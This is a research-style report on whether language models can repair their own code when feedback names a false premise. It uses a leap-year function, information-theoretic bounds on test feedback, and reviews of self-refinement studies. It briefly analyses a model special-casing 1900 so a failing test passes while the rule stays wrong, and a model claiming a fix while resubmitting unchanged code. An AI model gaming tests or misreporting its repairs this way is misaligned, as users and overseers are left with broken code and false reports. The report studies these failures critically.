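# Can a language model repair its own code when the feedback names a wrong premise?

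## The repair loop and two ways a program can be wrong

A large language model is a system that has learned from a very large body of text and code, and it can write a program from a task description in plain English. The first attempt often fails. Feedback-driven code repair means returning the failed program to the model that wrote it, with some account of the failure, and asking for a corrected version. Programmers can do this themselves by pasting the error message into a chat window, but many coding tools now do it automatically, sometimes several times for a single task.

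Whether the next attempt succeeds depends on what was wrong with the last one and what the feedback reveals about it. Some programs fail because of a mistake in implementing a sound idea. Others do exactly what was intended but rest on a false belief about the task, the software they use or the world. Feedback can identify such a belief as wrong without giving the correct one, and it is not obvious that this is enough for a repair.

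### One turn of the loop

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, define a repair loop as a cycle of generating, validating and repairing that ends with a valid result or at a fixed limit on attempts. A very small task is enough to show the steps. The model has to write a function that receives a year and returns true if it is a leap year in the civil calendar. Suppose it answers with one line:

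`return year % 4 == 0`

The sign `%` gives the remainder after division, so the function returns true for every year that is divisible by four.

The next step is to run the program on unit tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program must give. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which describes an early version of the method, defines the tests as pairs (i_k, o_k) and counts a program P as passing when P(i_k) = o_k for every k. Suppose the tests for the leap-year function are 2023 (false), 2024 (true) and 1900 (false). The function gets 2023 and 2024 right but returns true for 1900, so it fails that test.

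The surrounding software turns this result into a message and sends it to the model along with the task and the failed code. The model writes a revision, and the tests run again. Chen and colleagues stop the loop when the feedback is that the program is correct, or after ten turns, though most of their successful runs ended within three. Kiecker and colleagues also allowed up to ten repairs, across several tools and three inexpensive models, and found that the first three or four produced most of the gain.

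Passing the tests stops the loop, but it does not show that the program is right. *ExecCritic*, a system that allows five revisions after the first patch, treats a pass on its own test as "a stopping condition, not a claim of official correctness" (*ExecCritic*, 2026). If the leap-year tests had covered only 2023 and 2024, the wrong function would have passed, and the loop would have ended before its first repair.

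Tests fail in two ways that matter for repair. In an assertion failure, the program runs to the end but returns the wrong result, while in a crash it stops partway, for instance by calling a function that does not exist. Python's standard testing tool reports the two separately. In the sample run in PyMOTW's *unittest* tutorial, a false assertion counts as a "failure" and a runtime error as an "error". A crash usually comes with the line where execution stopped, which is often close to the fault. An assertion failure comes with the line of the check that failed, and PyMOTW leaves the reader to work out what that means. The leap-year function never crashes, and the only evidence that it is faulty is one wrong answer about 1900.

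### How much the feedback gives away

The least informative feedback is a verdict, which reports only whether the program passed or failed. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for code repair, uses the fixed sentence "The code is wrong. Please fix it." Feedback can also be limited to a verdict unintentionally. When *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) adapted that benchmark to Java, the original test scripts reported only pass or fail, without the location of the failure or the calls that led to it. The tests had to be moved into a standard Java testing framework to produce more useful feedback.

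A fuller message gives the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. For example, the function returned true for 1900, but the correct answer is false. Designs differ in how many such cases they show the model. In *From Failing to Passing*, Akli, Akli and colleagues (2026) give the model the number of passing and failing tests and the input and output of the first failing test, but withhold the remaining tests.

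Besides test results, the model can receive explanations in words. Naming feedback only identifies the wrong premise, as in "The function assumes that every year divisible by four is a leap year, and that is false." Supplying feedback also gives the right premise, as in "Century years divisible by 400 are leap years, and all other century years are not."

Published experiments seldom sort their explanations this way. Dai and colleagues had a model write review comments either with or without seeing the correct solution. A reviewer who has the solution can supply the right premise, but may instead point at a line and say how to rewrite it, without mentioning any premise. Naming a false premise can also amount to supplying the right one, if there is only one plausible alternative. In one of their examples, the comment written with the solution in view objects that the code passes `importKey()`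 a second argument it should not receive, and the obvious fix is to drop that argument. The leap-year premise has several plausible alternatives, so naming it does not supply the right one.

### Structural faults and premise faults

A structural fault is a mistake in carrying out a sound idea, such as a wrong operator, index or name. A premise is a statement that must be true for the program to be correct, and a premise fault is a premise that is false.

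The actual rule, from the U.S. Naval Observatory's *Leap Years*, is that years divisible by four are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. So 1700, 1800, 1900 and 2100 are ordinary years, while 1600, 2000 and 2400 are leap years. The one-line function has a premise fault, because it carries out a false rule perfectly. Now compare a function whose opening comment states the full rule, and whose code reads:

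`return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 and year % 400 == 0)`

The second "and" should be "or". Any number divisible by 400 is also divisible by 100, so the condition in brackets is never true and the function returns false for every year. It is wrong for 97 years in every 400, while the function with the false premise is wrong for three. The number of wrong answers is evidently a poor guide to the kind of fault.

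*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) offers a practical test for a closely related distinction, between code errors and code hallucinations. A fault is an error if a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what the program is grounded in, and a hallucination otherwise. A quicksort, a standard sorting method, with a wrong boundary contains an error, because the method is real and the boundary can be moved. Code that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` contains a hallucination, because the module does not exist and debugging can't help until something else replaces it. In the paper's benchmark of requests that no program can satisfy, 54% of responses contained invented code.

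The test separates the two leap-year functions. Someone who keeps the full rule fixed can repair the function with the stray "and" by changing one word. The one-line function already correctly implements the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, so repairing it requires giving up that rule.

This test has the advantage of needing only the program and the facts. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish a mistake, such as typing `pritn` for `print`, from a hallucination, such as calling a square-root function that the library does not contain. But they describe hallucinations partly by how confidently models produce them, which is harder to observe, and they concede that mistakes and hallucinations are difficult to tell apart because both appear as wrong output.

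### Premises about the task, the software and the world

Premises about the task concern what the program is supposed to do. Akli and colleagues argue that test failures can come from a wrong implementation of the specification or from a specification whose wording led the model to an unintended reading, and that most repair methods assume the former. Sometimes the specification doesn't state the intended behaviour at all. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) includes a model-written function that splits a sum of money between people. The function handles ordinary cases correctly, but given ten cents and zero people, it returns an empty list instead of raising an error as intended.

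Premises about software concern what existing code does. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), an agent compared two patches for a bug in how a program printed years. One patch called `format()`. The agent assumed this was Python's built-in function, worked out that either patch would print year 476 as "76", and judged the two equivalent. But the file defined its own function named `format`, which Python finds before the built-in, so the patch would have crashed. The agent's arithmetic was correct, and it reached the right answer when its instructions required it to look up each function's definition first.

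Premises about the world cover everything else the program takes for granted, such as physical constants, industry standards, file formats and calendars, including the leap-year rule.

This division roughly follows one in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which sorted by hand the faulty code that six models wrote for tasks from real Python projects. About 44% of the faults conflicted with the task's requirements. Regrouping the remaining categories gives about 48% for libraries, functions and the surrounding project, and 9% for background knowledge. The models are old (one was GPT-3.5-Turbo), so these shares are of historical interest. The 44% also includes some plain logic bugs that would count as structural faults here.

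Some cases are hard to classify. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "intent misuse", where a model picks a real function that is wrong for the purpose. In one case the code needed the length of a vector but called `np.abs`, which returns the absolute value of each component. The model could have picked the wrong name by mistake or had a false belief about what `np.abs` does. Dasu and colleagues count such a case as an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model claims behaviour that the function does not have.

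The one-line leap-year function is a little like this, since "every fourth year" was the real rule of the Julian calendar but is wrong for the civil calendar in use today. It still counts as a premise fault, because the repair has to replace the rule. The money-splitting function is harder to classify, as the model may never have considered the case of zero people. The perfect-debugger test also puts it with the premise faults, because a debugger could not learn from the code or the stated task that an empty list is wrong.

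### Four repairs of the leap-year function

Suppose the one-line function goes back to the model after failing on 1900. The revision might take any of four forms.

| Revision | 1900 | 2100 | 2000 | Wrong years, 1801–2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: `year % 4 == 0` | wrong | wrong | right | 3 |
| Special case: `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900` | right | wrong | right | 2 |
| No century years: `year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | right | right | wrong | 1 |
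| Full rule: `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | right | right | right | 0 |

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) documents a case of a model returning the same code as its repair, also in a program that involves leap years. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, blamed a misplaced `break` statement and then submitted a replacement that left the program unchanged. The paper also records repairs that alternate between two versions.

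Special-casing 1900 makes the failing test pass but leaves the general rule unchanged, so anyone who measures repair by the tests the model has seen would mistake it for a repair. Excluding every century year from the leap years does change the rule, and it gets 1900 and 2100 right. The new rule is still wrong for one year in 400, including 2000, and a test suite without such a year would accept it.

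Naming feedback does not rule this repair out. If the model is told only that not every year divisible by four is a leap year, a program that excludes all century years is consistent with that feedback, and so is one that excludes only 1900. Naming feedback contradicts only one of the four revisions, the unchanged program. Supplying feedback specifies which century years are leap years, so it contradicts every revision except the full rule.

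Feedback that names a wrong premise doesn't supply the right one, so the model has to get it from the task description, documentation it can open, or stored knowledge (what it learned in training). Stored knowledge will very probably be enough for leap years, since the rule appears in countless textbooks, but it won't be enough for a function that exists only in one company's private code. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) gives some evidence of how much missing information matters. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, an open model, made up to four repairs from compiler and test output. Its success rate over five tries was 84% with a basic prompt and 96% when the prompt also included context gathered by the paper's own tool. The gap suggests that four rounds of error messages don't make up for information the model lacks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of supplying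 information during repair, because the model had the added context from its first program onward.

The question is how often a model's next program rests on the right premise after feedback truthfully states that the current program's premise is false. This differs from how often the next program passes its tests, because a program can pass with a false premise or fail with the right one. The revision that excludes all century years passes the tests for 2023, 2024 and 1900, but its premise is still false. After feedback about century years, a model could also recall the full rule but write "and" where it needed "or". That revision would have the right premise but fail on 2024, which the original function got right.

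## Theory: how much a failed test reveals about its cause

A failed test shows that something is wrong with a program, but usually not what. In *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) use information theory to quantify how much a failed test reveals about which line is faulty. This analysis suits structural faults fairly well, but premise faults raise a further problem, because a model can identify the exact line that is wrong and still lack the information needed to correct it.

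### Bits about the faulty line

Suppose exactly one line of an n-line program is faulty, and call that unknown line L. Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about L. If p(i) is the probability that the fault is in line i, the entropy in bits is

H(L) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

The entropy of the fault's location among n lines is highest, at log₂ n bits, when every line is equally suspect. For 32 lines that is 5 bits, because five yes-or-no questions can single out one line if each question halves the number remaining.

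Feedback is informative to the extent that it lowers this entropy. The mutual information between L and a piece of feedback o is

I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

where H(L | o) is the average entropy that remains once the observer has seen o. Feedback that narrows 32 equally suspect lines to 8 leaves 3 bits, so it was worth 2.

A repair loop can return a verdict, the output (the value that the program returned) or a trace, which lists the values of the variables at every step of the run. The trace ends with the output, and comparing the output with the expected value gives the verdict. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that nothing computed from a signal alone can carry more information about the signal's source than the signal does. It follows that

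I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what the trace and the output together reveal about L:

I(L; trace) + I(L; output | trace) = I(L; output) + I(L; trace | output)

The second term on the left, the information the output adds once the trace is known, is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative. So the output can't reveal more about the cause than the trace does, and the same steps show that the verdict can't reveal more than the output.

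A verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. An output can carry more, but the leap-year function returns only true or false, so anyone who knows the expected value and the verdict can work out what it returned.

### Why a crash is usually closer to its cause

According to *PIE* (Voas, 1992), a fault causes a failure only if the run executes the faulty code (execution), the code corrupts the program's data (infection), and the corruption survives until it affects the output (propagation).

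*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the last stage fails. A function should add 2 to its input and return the remainder after division by 4, but it multiplies the input by 3 instead of adding 2. Given 5, the faulty line produces 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the test passes. Given 4, it produces 12 instead of 6, so the function returns 0 instead of 2 and the test fails. The remainder operation maps many different states to the same output, which is why a trace often carries strictly more information than an output. However, complete masking seems to be rare in small units of code. The study found essentially none in 386 real Java bugs when it tested single methods, but a rate of 11.4% when it ran a whole program with 132 of those bugs.

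A crash usually stops the run at the moment of infection or soon afterwards. Reading past the end of a list breaks a rule of the language, so the interpreter can raise an error whatever the program is for. A wrong answer breaks no such rule, so the corrupted state goes unreported until it reaches the test's own check.

Some failures, however, reveal little about their cause. In *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, Cleve and Zeller (2005) traced one such failure, a crash in the widely used C compiler GCC, to a call that passed the wrong arguments to a function. The call created a loop in the compiler's internal representation of the code, where one node became its own grandchild, and the loop led to the endless recursion that crashed the compiler.

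### Guessing edits and simulating runs

Adnan and Kuhn also calculate how slowly a model would learn from verdicts alone. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely edits is right. Finding it takes log₂ 1000, or about 10, bits of information. Trying one edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of providing all 10 bits. Otherwise, it eliminates a single candidate, which provides about 0.0014 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits per attempt.

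Testing candidates one at a time is wasteful. Cleve and Zeller's method works more like a binary search. In one example, a failing run and a passing run differed in 12 variables. Copying six of those values from the failing run into the passing one did not reproduce the failure, which narrowed the search to the other six, and further tests isolated one variable. A language model with good guesses can also get much more than 0.011 bits from a test. If it gives one edit a 50% chance of being right, testing that edit yields a full bit.

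A model can look up a program's values in a trace, but without one it has to simulate the run to find where the program went wrong. If the model gets each step right with probability 0.98, and its errors are independent, it simulates 50 steps correctly with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

The 98% is only an illustration, and it is too low for simple steps and current models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula, but in its experiments accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason before answering didn't have that problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of looking up a number and adding it to a running total. Under the formula, a 50% chance of completing 2,100 steps implies about 99.97% accuracy per step, which would give a 98% chance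 of completing 50 steps.

Real programs are harder to simulate. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning did best, correctly predicting the final output for 93% of shorter runs and 77% of longer ones. It correctly predicted the values of variables partway through a loop, which a trace provides, in only 65.5% of cases. Unfamiliar inputs can lower accuracy even on tiny functions. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) altered the inputs of a standard benchmark and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to 80%, although Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99%.

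### Information that a model can use

The model in a repair loop normally already has the program and the failing input, which together determine the entire trace for an ordinary deterministic program. An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore learn nothing from seeing the trace. The inequality's ranking of verdict, output and trace applies to an observer who can't see the program or can't work out what it does.

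Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that the observer is able to use. The uncertainty about Y, given X, is the lowest average surprise that any of those methods can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that method f assigns to the true answer y after seeing x. Usable information is the amount by which X lowers that uncertainty:

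I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Their example is an encrypted message. It contains as much information, in the ordinary sense, as the plain text, but a reader who cannot decrypt it can use almost none of that information. Decryption increases the usable information without adding anything new, so the data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. A trace similarly makes information about a program more usable.

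A model may still fail to extract the information in a trace, and extra material can make it perform worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that usable information can be negative for a single case, meaning that the model would have done better to ignore its input. *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) describes one such failure, in which a model fixed the right file when given a narrow selection of files but modified an unrelated library file when given a broader one.

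However, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes computation, which only makes the consequences of existing data easier to reach, from observation and independent verification, which can add something new. Computation alone can still achieve a lot. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the example of AlphaZero, which learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. But AlphaZero started with correct rules. The leap-year function contains a wrong one, so no amount of computation on it would show that 1900 should return false, and the expected output has to come from outside the function.

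### When the right rule is not in the program

Even structural faults are not always confined to a single line. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) cites an analysis of real Java bugs in which 76% spanned several lines and 30% involved missing code, for which there is no line to locate.

Premise faults fit the model even less well. Adnan and Kuhn recognise that when a program misreads its task, the trace "faithfully records a program that does the wrong thing". But their formulas measure only uncertainty about L and have no term for the premise that should replace the false one. Adding such a term is fairly simple, but what follows extends their reasoning and is not a result from their paper.

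The leap-year function has one line, so the entropy of L is log₂ 1 = 0, and there is nothing left to learn about where the fault is. The trace for 1900 shows a remainder of 0, a comparison that evaluates to true and a return value of true, all of which are correct under the rule in the code. Cleve and Zeller note that without a detailed specification it is impossible to tell whether a program's state is infected, and here the model has the specification wrong.

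Let R be the right rule, and suppose the only doubt is which of the century years 1900, 2000, 2100 and 2200 are leap years. There are then 16 possible rules, or 4 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. The expected output for 1900 eliminates the eight rules that make it a leap year. That leaves eight rules, or 3 bits of uncertainty, which the trace doesn't reduce. *Software Entropy* (2026) similarly defines the entropy of software as the uncertainty about an implementation given the tests it satisfies.

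After the test on 1900, naming feedback adds no information about R. The statement that not every year divisible by four is a leap year eliminates only the rule under which all four century years are leap years, and the test has already eliminated that rule. The statement may still help a model that has failed to draw this conclusion from the test. Naming feedback would be more informative in a larger program, where a failed test could leave dozens of premises as possible causes and the feedback would identify the false one. For the leap-year function, supplying feedback removes all 3 remaining bits of uncertainty about R.

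Assuming that all the rules are equally likely ignores the model's stored knowledge. If the model gives the true rule a 90% probability after the test and divides the rest equally among the other seven, only about 0.75 bits of uncertainty remain. For a rule that exists only in a company's private documents, a figure close to 3 bits is more realistic. The model then needs the documents or more tests. For example, the expected output for 2000 would eliminate half of the remaining rules.

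Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, reach a similar ranking by a different method. In one example, a learner must find a hidden sequence of k correct reasoning steps, with m options for each step. They measure difficulty by the transfer eluder dimension, which reflects how long the learner can keep making attempts before the feedback determines the right answer. The table gives the dimension's order of growth and its value for m = 10 and k = 5, ignoring constant factors.

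| Feedback on each attempt | Growth of difficulty | 10 options, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is right | m^k | 100,000 |
| Position of the first mistake | m × k | 50 |
| Correction of the first mistake | k | 5 |
| The full correct sequence | constant | 1 |

Telling the learner where its first mistake is comes closest to naming the wrong premise, and it is much more helpful than a pass/fail verdict. But the learner still has to try the options for that step one by one, and the theory assumes that the right option is among them. That assumption may not hold for a model that has never come across the right premise.

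### Four steps to a corrected premise

To correct a false premise deliberately, a model has to notice the failure, diagnose which premise is false, have the right premise available, and act on it by writing code that follows it. The probability of success is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

P(corrected) = P(notice) × P(diagnose) × P(have premise) × P(act)

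A failing test completes the first step, provided the loop returns the result. The second step, diagnosis, is harder. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models reviewing unstructured reasoning tended to place their error later than the first mistake, and so missed the root cause. On the third step, the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a model's own critique cannot identify missing information when the error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. The last step can fail because of an ordinary structural fault, such as writing "and" instead of "or".

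The probabilities in the next table are invented. They describe a model that seldom knows the right premise.

| Step | Failing test only | Naming feedback | Supplying feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Diagnose the false premise | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Have the right premise | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Act on it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Premise corrected | 21% | 26% | 86% |

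A model's chance of success is a product of probabilities, so a model with a 30% chance of having the right premise cannot succeed more than 30% of the time, however good the diagnosis. For that model, feedback that names the wrong premise raises the success rate by only 5 percentage points. If the model has the right premise 95% of the time, the same improvement in diagnosis raises the success rate from 68% to 83%.

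Models don't always follow these steps in order. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected 29% when asked to check and revise them. Li suggests that a model can fix an error it hasn't recognised by solving the problem again. A program could acquire the right premise in the same way, so the product covers deliberate corrections but not lucky ones. This is one reason to compare repair with resampling, which also gives the model another chance to be right.

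### Predictions that experiments can test

Adnan and Kuhn derive five hypotheses from their argument:

1. Traces repair some failures that remain when the model has already seen the failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
2. Models often resubmit the same or nearly the same code when feedback does not locate the fault, and traces make this less common.
3. When the failing test is hidden and the model receives only a verdict, repair attempts do no better than fresh samples.
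4. Traces help with slips in implementation, but not with a misread task, a wrong algorithm or missing functionality.
5. One trace works at least as well as several shown together, and costs less.

In the paper's experiment, traces clearly outperformed resampling on only one of three benchmarks. The fourth hypothesis is the most relevant to premise faults, but testing it properly requires someone to label the cause of each failure, which the paper leaves to future work.

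Extended to premises, the argument also predicts that feedback naming the wrong premise will help most when the model can state the right one if asked directly, and will help little when it can't. Feedback that supplies the right premise should help in both cases, but its advantage over naming the wrong one should be larger when the model can't state the right one itself. Another test that distinguishes between the remaining rules, such as one for the year 2000, should be more useful than a more detailed trace of the run on 1900. When naming the wrong premise fails, the next program should often replace it with a new false premise. For example, a model that has learned that 1900 is not a leap year may exclude every century year.

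## Experiments on self-refinement without external verification

A failing test is external verification, meaning a check that does not come from the model itself. Without such a check, the simplest substitute is to ask the model to review and revise its own work, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. Premise faults are hard to correct this way because the model reviews the program with the same stored knowledge it used to write it.

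### Self-Refine and its gains

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known early method. One model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and then writes a new answer, given all the earlier attempts and feedback. The model repeats the last two steps up to four times, or until the feedback calls for no more changes. The prompts include examples of good feedback, which point to a specific part of the answer and propose a concrete change.

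Across seven tasks and three main models, self-refinement raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. For example, the preference score for GPT-4's dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. In school mathematics, where each question has a single right answer, GPT-3.5 gained nothing, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gained 0.2 points each. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the mathematics problems. Gains in mathematics exceeded 5 points only when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

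Two of the seven tasks involved code, but neither involved repairing a wrong program. One was to make programs faster, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. The other was to make programs more readable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, points out that the readability score was the share of variables that GPT-4 judged to have suitable names, and that nothing checked what the programs did. Renaming `year` in the one-line leap-year function, for example, could have raised its score without changing what the function does.

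### How answer labels inflate a result

Other early studies did report better reasoning after self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced those gains to labels, the correct answers that come with a benchmark. The earlier experiments had used them to decide when to stop:

1. The model answers a question.
2. The software compares the answer with the label.
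3. If they match, the loop ends and the answer stands.
4. If they don't, the model reviews its answer and tries again.

This procedure can never turn a right answer into a wrong one, and every lucky new guess counts as a correction. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with labels and then without them, allowing up to two rounds of correction.

| Model and task | First answer | With labels | Without labels |
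|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

On the commonsense questions, random guessing with correctness labels would produce most of GPT-3.5's improvement. Each question has five options, so four remain after a wrong answer. Guessing at random among those four, with up to two tries and a label that ends the loop when an answer is correct, would fix half of the wrong answers on average. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% in the table.

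The effect is easy to write down. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The final accuracy is then

with labels: a + (1 − a)f

without labels: a + (1 − a)f − ab

Without labels to show which first answers are wrong, the review improves accuracy only if a < f / (f + b), where a is the fraction of first answers that are correct, f is the fraction of wrong answers the review fixes, and b is the fraction of correct answers it breaks. As a rises, there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more correct answers that the review could break.

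*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case of review lowering accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model's first programs solved 156 of them, or 95.1%. A filter was meant to send only doubtful programs for review, but it searched for phrases that also occur in ordinary code comments, so it flagged all 164. The review fixed 4 of the 8 wrong programs but broke 51 of the 156 right ones, and accuracy fell to 66.5%. It fixed 50% of the wrong programs and broke 33% of the right ones, and at those rates a review raises accuracy only when the initial accuracy is below about 60%. If correctness labels had been used to keep the right programs unchanged, the same revisions would have raised accuracy to 97.6%.

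Huang and colleagues also found that some review prompts contained information missing from the first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a sentence that included a long list of concepts, and the review prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When the first prompt was made fuller, a single answer scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

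*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, found no convincing demonstration that a model could correct itself using feedback it had been prompted to write, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction, such as those whose answers split into parts that are easy to check. Correction worked with reliable external feedback, and could also work after large-scale training in self-correction.

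### Detecting, locating and correcting errors

A failed self-correction could mean that the model didn't notice the error, couldn't find it, or couldn't fix it. Li's experiment on school mathematics measured these abilities separately. Each of the three models attempted 500 of the harder problems, and Li returned their wrong solutions. The models had to judge whether each solution was correct, and to correct it with and without a hint about where the error was. The hints came from the models themselves.

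| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected without hint | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

DeepSeek, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls a paradox. This experiment can't establish whether the pattern is real, because DeepSeek made only 30 errors. The 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models, and three more corrections would have brought it level with GPT-3.5.

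According to the abstract, hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected more errors with them. The hints clearly hurt the other two models. A model that gets the location of its error wrong may rewrite a correct step and leave the faulty one unchanged, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from accurate hints.

The recognition rates are also hard to interpret, because Li asked only about wrong solutions. A model that rejected every solution would score 100%. For the same reason, the correction rates don't measure how often the same prompt would have made a correct solution wrong.

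Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The paper reports that 44% of DeepSeek's errors came from misreading or wrongly setting up the problem, compared with 25% for GPT-3.5. These errors resemble false premises about a task, so the explanation is relevant to this report. However, the models classified their own errors, and the classification probably covered only some of them, because no whole number of errors out of 30 comes to 44%.

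Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used a different design to separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it. Tsui placed the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message, and let the model continue. If a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" when the user writes it but not when it appears in its own answer, it can't be short of arithmetic. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer) / (accuracy after the same error from the user)

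If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message but 20% when it is in the model's own output, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, so the 64.5% average doesn't apply to them.

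However, Tsui had inserted most of these errors, and the model often had the knowledge to correct them. When errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected were presented as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The rest could include errors that reflect the model's beliefs.

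The blind spot may also matter less in a repair loop than in a single long answer, because the loop usually returns the failed program in a new message, which is closer to Tsui's second condition. But making the program appear to come from someone else doesn't change what the model knows about leap years.

### Knowing what to check

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult questions in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against that question's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models had up to five turns and decided when to stop revising.

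Between the first turn and the fifth, the models' pass rates changed by −2.5 to +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5% to 31.3%, and GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. These models date from 2025, so their absolute pass rates are out of date. The results with the checklist are more interesting.

In one condition, the models received all the criteria but no indication of which ones they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose to 75.8%, and the pass rate of Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often make a correction but can't identify what needs correcting. When the models received only half of the criteria, they satisfied those and still struggled with the rest.

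The checklists are similar to feedback that names a wrong premise, but not identical. Some criteria only state a requirement, such as identifying the main phenomenon in a passage. But most of the checklists were written by models that were given the reference answer, so other criteria may well reveal part of it. The jump to 75.8% therefore comes partly from knowing what to check and partly from being told some of the right answer.

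Lee and colleagues also examined why DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, failed to improve. Its reasoning became about 70% shorter after the first turn. In one example, the model reviewed its previous solution in the third turn, found it logically consistent, and concluded that no changes were needed. A program that correctly implements a false rule would also pass a review for logical consistency.

### One round on identical programs

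Most comparisons of refinement methods let each method generate its own first answer, so some of the difference can be luck. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) avoids this problem by having Self-Refine and Self-Debug revise the same first program. Self-Debug also returns the results of running the program. The paper tests seven models on three Python benchmarks, for a total of 21 combinations.

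Self-Debug raised accuracy in 16 combinations, by up to 9.57 points, and left it unchanged in five. Self-Refine lowered accuracy in 16, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in only four. It often broke more programs than it repaired, whereas Self-Debug rarely broke a correct one. Self-Refine also used more text than Self-Debug, so its worse results can't be explained by using too little. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* similarly found that Self-Refine did not reliably improve correctness on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems.

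This comparison is the most direct evidence about code, since the starting programs were identical and only the source of the feedback changed. However, it covers programs in general and doesn't separate premise faults from structural ones.

### Why CorrectBench found gains

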